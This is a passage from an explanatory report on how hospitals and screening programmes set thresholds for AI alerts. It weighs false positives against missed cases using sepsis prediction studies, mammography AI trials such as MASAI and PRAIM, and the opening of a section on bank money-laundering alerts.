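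Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 2 had a precision of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. In the last row of the table, every score above the threshold is an alert, and an alert is correct only if sepsis began within the next 12 hours. By that measure, there were 20 to 34 false alerts for each correct one.

The real sensitivity was lower than 60%. The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. They made up 10% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Doctors may have recognised many of these cases on their own, but the alert could not have helped.

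The model had its lowest precision at Michigan because it was much worse there at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, and that higher base rate should have made Michigan's flags more reliable. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan would have had a precision of about 39%, three times the actual figure.

Michigan and Oregon contributed only tertiary hospitals, which treat the most complicated cases. Fewer than half of their sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory. Sepsis that begins later in a stay is harder to predict because many inpatients without sepsis also have abnormal blood pressure or failing organs. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within one group of hospitals in Massachusetts, where version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in the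 emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Long stays also create more opportunities for a false positive, because a single score above the threshold is enough to flag a visit. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

### One threshold for every hospital

Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). If a regulator had made 25 the national standard, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to find that many. The other three systems would have found more than 60%, but with more false positives than at their own thresholds. A national threshold of 37 would have suited Emory but caused Michigan to miss many more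 patients, while a threshold of 14 would have suited Michigan but given the other three far more alerts.

Each hospital system had adjusted the model to its own patients, so a score of 25 at Michigan may not mean the same as a score of 25 at Emory. These adjustments probably explain some of the range from 14 to 37. A hospital that adjusts the model still can't borrow another hospital's threshold.

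The right threshold can differ even within one organisation. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all visits and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. At 9, the model flagged 21% of visits and found 82% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 11%. This method doesn't account for the base rate or the consequences of each type of error, so neither threshold is necessarily the best for care.

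Tuttle and colleagues show how a single threshold performs in different age groups. They ran an unadjusted version 2 silently at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, using Epic's suggested threshold of 25. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Cases missed | Specificity | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
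| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | 35 | 99% | about 60 | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 59% | 183 | 91% | about 1,430 | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | 181 | 68% | about 2,340 | 14% |

The model missed nearly two-thirds of sepsis cases in the youngest group and flagged nearly a third of the oldest patients without it. People over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays and about 60% of the false positives.

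If a missed case does the same harm at every age, and so does a false alarm, a hospital should set its thresholds so that patients who score right at them are equally likely to have sepsis in every age group, rather than simply giving every group the same sensitivity. The higher precision among young patients suggests that a lower threshold for them might find more cases without too many false alarms. But the youngest group had only 54 cases, and the hospital would first have to check how many young patients scoring just below 25 turned out to have sepsis.

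### Counting by patient or by prediction

Tuttle and colleagues calculated the model's precision in two ways, using the same hospitals and threshold. It was 14.5% when they counted by patient, or about 6 false alerts for each true one, and 4% when they counted by prediction, or 24 for each true one.

The patient count has one result per hospital stay. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. For the prediction count, they assessed each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

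The precision of a sepsis alert system can depend on whether its alerts are counted by patient or by hour. Suppose one patient on a ward has high scores for ten hours after an operation and goes home well. Another has high scores for 20 hours on the first day, improves, and has high scores again for the eight hours before sepsis begins on the third day. The system has one true positive and one false positive when counted by patient, a precision of 50%. It has 8 true positives and 30 false positives when counted by hour, a precision of 21%. The patient count ignores the second patient's 20 hours of false alerts because a correct one came later.

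Counting patients also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis usually leave sooner. Their median stay at Tufts was under five hours, so most had little time to set off a false alert, while the median for patients with sepsis was nearly seven days.

The time allowed for a prediction to come true matters as much as the unit. In the Houston study of version 1, the system raised an alert in 7,183 visits. Sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 550 of them, a precision of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the visit, even before the alert, raises the number to 2,253 and precision to 31.4%. At the four health systems, version 2 raised 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one when sepsis had to begin within four hours, but only 4 to 8 when it could begin at any time in the rest of the stay.

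Whether to count patients or predictions depends on what staff have to do after each alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watchlist that a nurse reviews once a shift, later alerts add almost no work, and the patient count is a fairly good measure of the burden. If every alert interrupts a doctor, the prediction count is a better measure. In the threshold formula, c is the cost of one review, so a hospital that takes its precision from the patient count but reviews every repeat alert will underestimate its costs several times over.

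The AUROC at Tufts was 0.86 when calculated by patient but 0.62 when calculated by prediction, a larger drop than elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction with a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an 8-hour horizon. Tufts used the unadjusted model. Its figure also averages separate hourly results and leaves out the first two hours, so the studies don't measure quite the same thing.

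### Muting repeat alerts

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for a few hours after the first one, to protect staff from alarm fatigue. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low.

At Tufts, the same mute lowered the prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay. If the system raises a false alert at noon and the patient's condition worsens at six, the mute hides the later, correct warning. A lower threshold produces more early alerts and therefore more muted hours, so it can reduce the number of useful warnings even if staff never tire of the alerts.

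The calculation may overstate the harm because it leaves out any benefit from a nurse watching the patient more closely after the first alert. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score override the mute, but neither study tested this.

### What counts as sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a definition to patient records. Definitions differ, so a flag that is correct under one can be a false positive under another. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. For the same visits, they counted 3,881 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition and 2,366 under the one American hospitals use for federal quality reports. The model's precision was 11.4% under Sepsis-3 and between 5.9% and 6.8% under the other two, though not all of these figures come from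 the same threshold.

Sepsis-3, as these studies applied it, requires doctors to have ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated is therefore never counted as a missed case. An alert can also be wrongly counted as correct if it prompts a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture for someone whose organs are failing for another reason. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where staff at the four sites could see the alerts. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't rise when version 2 replaced version 1, which suggests that the effect was small. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham studies avoided this problem by keeping the scores hidden.

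### TREWS and the problem of who responds quickly

Accuracy alone doesn't show that alerts help patients. The best-known evidence that they do comes from another American system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits to five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, so there were fewer than two false alerts for each confirmed one. The system's sensitivity was 82%. The version at one hospital raised an alert only after a sign of organ failure appeared, which probably improved its precision but also gave less warning.

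A study of 6,877 patients with sepsis flagged by TREWS compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to Azamfirei and colleagues.

However, patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. Suppose the alert has no effect, but 14% of sepsis patients die on well-staffed wards, which confirm alerts quickly, and 18% die on busy wards, which confirm them slowly. Mortality would be four percentage points lower with a fast response, entirely because of staffing. Critics raised this kind of objection in 2022 and said the findings were likely to be severely biased. The TREWS researchers replied in *RE: Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that the criticism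 relied on unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians behave.

Even without bias, the study would only show that a quick response to an alert is better than a slow one. It had no group of patients treated without TREWS, so it can't show how many of the flagged patients a nurse would have noticed anyway. A before-and-after study of the Epic model included patients treated without alerts and found 44% lower odds of death with them, but Dutta and colleagues consider it prone to bias. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

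### Randomised trials

The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler alert on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. It flagged patients with at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which groups of wards adopt the intervention in random order. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software ran silently on every ward at first, and every two months another group of wards was due to start seeing its alerts. A nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge each visible alert.

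Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those on wards without them. After adjustment for time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Critical Care Reviews notes that this result depends heavily on the adjustment. Wards adopted the alerts as the pandemic went on, and 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 at admission on wards with alerts, compared with 5.2% on wards without them. Because patients on wards with alerts were sicker, similar death rates could hide a real benefit, but an error in the adjustment could also make a benefit appear where there was none. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) accepted the result, while Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not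 really* rejected it.

The trial also found possible harms. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. Their odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, and emergency calls of the kind used for cardiac arrest were more common. But these patients had fewer new infections with drug-resistant bacteria, so the alerts' effect on harms from antibiotics is unclear.

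*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial in a Thai hospital that randomised groups of patients. When a machine-learning alert was in use, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment may not save many lives, though. *Refining trial design in sepsis management* (Helms, Póvoa and Jaber, 2024) discusses a large stepped-wedge trial in which emergency departments aimed to complete a set of sepsis treatments within an hour, but in-hospital deaths within 28 days did not fall.

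### How many false alerts clinicians accepted in Utah

Few hospitals state their tolerance for false positives before they see a system's results. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes an emergency department in Utah where clinicians asked in advance for a sensitivity of 80% and fewer than 15 false alerts a day. The hospital then tested the alert on 93,773 visits over 15 months. Of the patients seen, 352 had severe sepsis or septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

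| Threshold | Sensitivity | False alerts a day | Precision | Extra false alerts for each extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 54% | 3.3 | 11.4% | |
| 0.05 (used) | 76% | 9.6 | 5.8% | 37 |
| 0.026 | 85% | 15.0 | 4.2% | 79 |
| 0.017 | 89% | 20.3 | 3.3% | about 170 |

The threshold in use narrowly missed the sensitivity target but stayed well within the limit on false alerts. A threshold of 0.036 would have met both targets, with 12 false alerts a day. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows that clinicians willing to accept up to 15 false alerts a day were accepting about 79 for each extra patient found near that limit.

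Clinicians cared about the kind of alert as well as the number. During development, they tended to reject alerts based only on vital signs, so the hospital moved the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival, when more blood results were available. Accuracy barely changed, but clinicians trusted the alerts much more. The delay may have been worthwhile, because an alert that staff dismiss saves no time.

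### Are the false alerts worth it?

About 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. If an hour's delay in treatment raises the risk of death by 4%, treating a patient an hour earlier lowers it by about 0.4 percentage points, which saves roughly one life for every 250 patients. Suppose doctors have already noticed half of the patients the alert correctly flags, and the alert gets the other half treated an hour earlier. It would then save roughly one life for every 500 true positives.

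If six patients were flagged wrongly for each one flagged correctly, as at Tufts, staff would review 3,500 patients for each life saved. At five minutes each, that would take about 290 hours. Most people would consider a life worth that much time, even if repeat alerts made the reviews take several times as long. The harm from unnecessary treatment is a more serious concern. If doctors gave unnecessary antibiotics to 5% of the 3,000 patients flagged wrongly, that would be 150 people for each life saved, and some would have serious side effects.

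SCREEN's adjusted result implies that alerts prevented one death for every 206 patients screened. About 15% of patients on the wards with visible alerts triggered one, so this is roughly one death prevented for every 30 patients flagged, over 100 times the benefit calculated above. The trial's patients and alert rule were different, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either the alerts helped in ways other than faster antibiotics, such as closer monitoring, or the adjusted estimate is too high. The true benefit could also be close to zero if the result of the one-hour treatment trial applies more widely, in which case no number of false alerts would be worthwhile.

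L is therefore much more uncertain than the false-positive rate. To resolve this uncertainty, researchers would need a trial in which some wards, chosen at random, see the alerts while the software runs silently on the others. Another study of version 2's accuracy would not be enough. The trial would need to record how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics, how many patients without sepsis receive them, how long staff spend on each alert, and how many patients die. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts, so the best time for such a trial is before a hospital introduces them.

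Deaths are the hardest of these outcomes to measure. SCREEN needed an estimated 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. Detecting a fall of 0.1 percentage points would take about 45 times as many patients, which only a large group of hospitals could provide. A single hospital could at least measure how quickly patients get antibiotics and how many courses are unnecessary.

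Until such results exist, the evidence supports a mild follow-up, such as asking a nurse to examine the patient. This may help, since among the cases that version 2 caught at the four health systems, its median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. The evidence weighs against giving antibiotics based on a score. At Mass General Brigham, precision never rose above 50% even at the highest thresholds, and the model had a net benefit only where a false positive did little harm.

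## AI reading of breast-screening X-rays

Breast-screening programmes invite healthy women, mostly between 50 and 70, for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) every one to three years. In a typical round, the scan reveals cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Programmes often limit the share of women they call back for more tests, which makes their tolerance for false positives explicit. The evidence is also better than for sepsis alerts, because a large randomised trial has measured how AI affects both missed cancers and false positives.

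### From scan to biopsy

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, they usually discuss it with a colleague, and if doubts remain, the programme recalls the woman. She may then have more X-rays, an ultrasound or an MRI scan, and some women also have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for testing. Screening statistics count a false positive only when a programme recalls a woman who turns out not to have cancer. If software flags a mammogram and the radiologists dismiss the flag, the check takes them a minute or two and the woman never hears about it.

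Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German programme. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists discussed 118 at a meeting and recalled 42. Of those 42, ten had a biopsy and six had cancer. The other 36 were false positives. About four of them had a biopsy, and the rest had extra imaging and an anxious wait, though the programme usually finishes its tests within two weeks when there is no cancer.

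The British programme considers a recall rate below 9% acceptable. If screening finds eight cancers per 1,000 women, that limit allows about ten false positives per cancer. The five British services studied by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* recalled 4.0% of women, with four false positives per cancer. German radiologists working without AI recalled 3.8%, with about five false positives per cancer. Swedish radiologists recalled 1.9%, with about three, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

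American radiologists recall roughly one woman in ten. A clinic that did so and found five cancers per 1,000 women would have 19 false positives for each cancer. Usually only one radiologist reads an American scan, so colleagues do not meet to review doubtful recalls. In Germany, radiologists cleared nearly two-thirds of the women they discussed at such meetings. The comparison is rough, because countries screen different age groups at different intervals. Recall rates also depend on how many women are attending for the first time, with no earlier scan for comparison. In the German study's group without AI, the statistically adjusted recall rate was 9.6% at a first screening and 2.6% at later ones.

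A programme could meet any recall limit by missing cancers, so programmes also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening.

### The MASAI trial

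In 2021 and 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either standard double reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

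Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists, and so tried to put automation bias to good use. A low score, which meant that cancer was unlikely, should make radiologists slower to recall a woman, and a high score should make them look harder at the scan.

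Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening, and Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
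| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives. This improved the trade-off between finding cancers and avoiding false positives, which a lower threshold cannot do, so the programme didn't have to decide how many more false positives it would tolerate.

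Radiologists kept false positives down by rejecting many of the software's flags. Transpara labelled the 655 scans with the highest scores as extra high risk, and the trial's instructions were to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 automatically could have added up to 400 false positives, an increase of about half.

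The benefit may also depend on the radiologists' experience with the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the first 80,033 women, among whom radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading. Among the remaining women, the rates were roughly 7 and 4.5 per 1,000, calculated by subtracting the early results from the final totals. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more, but the later group is small enough that chance could explain part of the difference.

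MASAI mainly tested whether halving much of the reading would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The estimate was a 12% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the result met that standard. The fall amounts to about 11 cancers, 82 against 93, and could easily be due to chance, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports it as an established reduction.

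The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, in a country that already recalled very few women. An American clinic where one person reads each X-ray and 10% of women are recalled has more false positives to remove and no second reading to eliminate, so its results could be quite different.

### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose when to use AI

Eisemann and colleagues' German study, PRAIM, was over four times the size of MASAI and included 119 radiologists, 12 screening sites and machines from five manufacturers. Its software, Vara, tagged more than half of all scans as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of those scans to be clear, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision.

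In the group read with AI, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false positives for each cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose scans Vara had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 false positives for each cancer, compared with a programme average of roughly five. A programme could start reducing false positives by cutting those recalls, but if radiologists stopped reading scans tagged as normal altogether, they would miss the 20 cancers.

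Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, with no randomisation, and could often see Vara's "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. As a result, the AI group contained more easy scans than the control group.

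The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether Vara had tagged them as normal. This adjustment changed the results substantially.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
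|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, radiologists using AI recalled more women than those not using it. After adjustment, they recalled slightly fewer, and their advantage in finding cancer more than doubled. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups differed, but it can only account for things the researchers recorded. If radiologists tended to use the AI viewer when they were less tired, for instance, some of its apparent benefit would come from that. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias by estimating the effect of an imaginary intervention that should have done nothing. The estimate was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but its margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, which is large compared with the 17.6% benefit estimated for the real software.

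PRAIM's finding on false positives is therefore weaker than MASAI's, despite its size. But PRAIM covers more machines and radiologists, and its result for cancer detection is in the same direction as MASAI's.

### A software update in Scotland

A system can lose its calibration because of a change unrelated to the AI or the women being screened. In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers tested a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 screening scans taken between 2016 and 2019. At its manufacturer's recommended threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the screening programme had recalled.

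Mia ranked the scans well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its threshold was far too low for scans from these mammography machines. Nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of machine before. The manufacturer used a sample of local scans to choose a higher threshold, which revealed a second problem. On each of four machines, the share of women Mia would recall jumped on the date the machine's software was upgraded. At the new threshold, Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women a month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it.

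Nobody had changed Mia, and the radiologists' recall decisions hardly changed with the new images. The first reader's monthly recall rate was between 4% and 7% before the upgrade and between 3% and 8% after it. Monitoring only the radiologists' recall rate would have given no sign of a problem.

The manufacturer then set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. These thresholds produced the following results on 45,444 scans that the manufacturer hadn't used for the recalibration.

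| | Original threshold | Recalibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Women Mia would recall | 48.3% | 13.0% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening | 298 | 277 |
| False positives | 21,631 | 5,619 |
| Precision | 1.4% | 4.7% |

Recalibration removed about 16,000 false positives but made Mia miss 21 more cancers, or roughly one for every 760 false positives avoided. The programme's radiologists had found all 21, so keeping human readers alongside Mia would probably have reduced the number missed. The 13% recall rate is still well above the British limit, and Mia could not have made the recall decisions alone.

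Grampian later used a newer version of Mia on live scans in the GEMINI study. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the team first tuned and validated the thresholds on past scans from the same programme.

### Other machines and countries

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software silently at 12 screening sites in London in 2023, with thresholds based on scans from 2016. In about the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software ranked scans as well as it had on the old data, so the high recall rates were again due to the thresholds.

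The silent trial revealed the problem before it could affect any woman, but it was much less useful for measuring missed cancers. The first period covered 3,678 scans, which at the trial's average rate would include about 29 cancers, too few to show whether sensitivity had changed. A high recall rate shows up within weeks, but a fall in sensitivity can go undetected for years, until interval cancers appear.

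Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared machines within one Swiss programme. They ran a third system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past scans from three types of machine, first with a single threshold for all three and then with a separate threshold for each type.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
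| Flagged at a shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, a woman's chance of being flagged depended heavily on which machine her local site used. Philips machines produced the fewest flags, but the software missed a third of the cancers on those scans. Separate thresholds reduced flags across the programme by nearly a third and caught two more cancers. The gain may be smaller in practice, because Blum and colleagues tested the thresholds on the same scans they had used to choose them. Results on Philips scans remained poor, because changing the threshold can't make the software better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

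Blum and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives the two measures equal weight, so with about one cancer for every 173 healthy women, it allows up to 173 more false flags for each additional cancer found. That number might be reasonable if radiologists reviewed every flag, but it would be far too high if each flag led to a recall.

An update to the AI can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI had used, with the newer version 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian scans. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. But the share of women with the top score also rose among those whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, from 25.2% to 31.4%. Radiologists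 who trust a score of 10 might find it harder to clear those women. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%.

MASAI therefore doesn't show how many false positives a programme would have with version 2.1. Even version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of scans in MASAI, a Swedish trial, and 10.1% in Norway. MASAI used GE machines and included women in their forties, while the Norwegian scans came from Siemens machines and women aged 50 to 69. A programme that copied MASAI's rules in Norway would have needed more second readings than the Swedish figures suggest.

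### Overdiagnosis

In all these comparisons, finding a cancer counts as a success, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit, which is a much greater harm than an unnecessary recall, yet her result counts as a true positive in screening statistics. In the threshold formula, L is zero for an overdiagnosed cancer, and the harm of treatment has to be subtracted.

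The types of cancer found give some indication of how many are harmless, though nobody can tell which individual ones are. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Only some cases become invasive. In PRAIM, AI support was associated with the detection of one more cancer per 1,000 women, and DCIS accounted for 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the extra detection is overdiagnosis.

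MASAI's results are more encouraging. Of its 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. None of the extra DCIS was low-grade, and more than half was high-grade, which is likely to become invasive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

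A small tumour that hasn't spread may be a dangerous cancer caught early or one that was never going to spread, and the extra cancers found with AI-supported reading in the MASAI trial were probably a mixture of the two. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But AI-supported reading also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six under standard reading.

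Interval cancers, which cause symptoms before the next screening, provide a better test because they were not harmless. If AI found only harmless extra cancers, the number of interval cancers would stay the same. In MASAI, the AI-supported group had about 11 fewer interval cancers, with fewer large ones (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the types with a poorer outlook (43 compared with 59). This supports the view that some of the extra detections prevented harm. However, the overall difference could be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report the differences by type only descriptively.

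The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is less useful as a reply to the concern about overdiagnosis, because overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had not changed, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

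Even if the fall of 11 is real, about 65 extra cancers remain unexplained. They may not be overdiagnosed, since many cancers take longer than two years to cause symptoms. If they would have grown, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers among the women who had AI-supported reading than among the other women. Most of the 65 were probably harmless if later rounds find as many cancers in both groups.

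Kelly and colleagues' older scans suggest that early detection accounts for at least part of the increase. Their software flagged 25% of the scans of women who later had an interval cancer, and the same share for women whose cancer was found at the next screening three years later. But it marked the exact spot in only 58% of the flagged interval cancers and 53% of the flagged cancers found at the next screening. In the remaining cases, the flag may have been right by luck, and a recall might not have found the tumour.

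Whether overdiagnosis outweighs the benefit of the extra detections depends on how the harm of treating a harmless cancer compares with the good of finding a dangerous one earlier. If the good is, on average, ten times the harm, the extra detections are worthwhile unless more than 91% of them are harmless. If it is only twice the harm, the limit is 67%. The average benefit could be modest, because treatment often works just as well for a cancer found at the next round. None of these studies measured deaths from breast cancer. Doing so would settle the question but would require many more women and many more years.

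According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography reading with reported results when its interval-cancer findings appeared in January 2026. Hernström and colleagues mentioned other trials being planned or starting in 2025 that divide the work between software and radiologists in different ways. PRAIM's researchers plan to follow their participants for two to three years, which should also show how many of the 1,156 safety-net alerts that radiologists saw and rejected were early warnings of cancer.

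A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustMRI uses AI to select women for an MRI scan after radiologists have cleared their mammograms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial offered places to women whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. It randomly assigned half of those who joined to have the scan. The main outcome is the number of advanced cancers over 27 months, including interval cancers and tumours that have reached the lymph nodes. A fall in that number would be stronger evidence of benefit than a rise in the number of cancers found.

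## Bank alerts for money laundering

Money laundering means moving money to hide its criminal origin. A drug dealer might pay cash into several accounts and pass it between companies until it looks like ordinary income. The law requires banks to watch for such payments and report them. A private company therefore flags the payments and reviews them first, while the police and prosecutors decide what to do about the customer.

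The split between banks, which file reports, and investigators, who use them, distorts the choice of threshold. A bank can be fined heavily for missing a case, while much of the burden of a needless report falls on investigators and customers. The bank also rarely learns which of its reports were useful.

### From payment to investigation

Monitoring software compares payments with known patterns of crime and sometimes with the customer's past behaviour, according to Swift, which runs the main international messaging network for banks. One such pattern is a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, because American banks must report larger cash transactions automatically. When payments match a pattern, the software raises an alert. An analyst then closes the alert, asks colleagues to look into the customer, or files a suspicious activity report. The minimum for such a report is $5,000 in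 most cases, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which passes them to investigators or lets investigators search a database.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, has the fullest American count of alerts. The main source for counts of suspicious activity reports is *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit. European figures are older. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) gives counts for Italy, and ACAMS's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Varies Significantly Across Europe* compares the 12 largest European markets.

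| Stage | Count | Period | Source |
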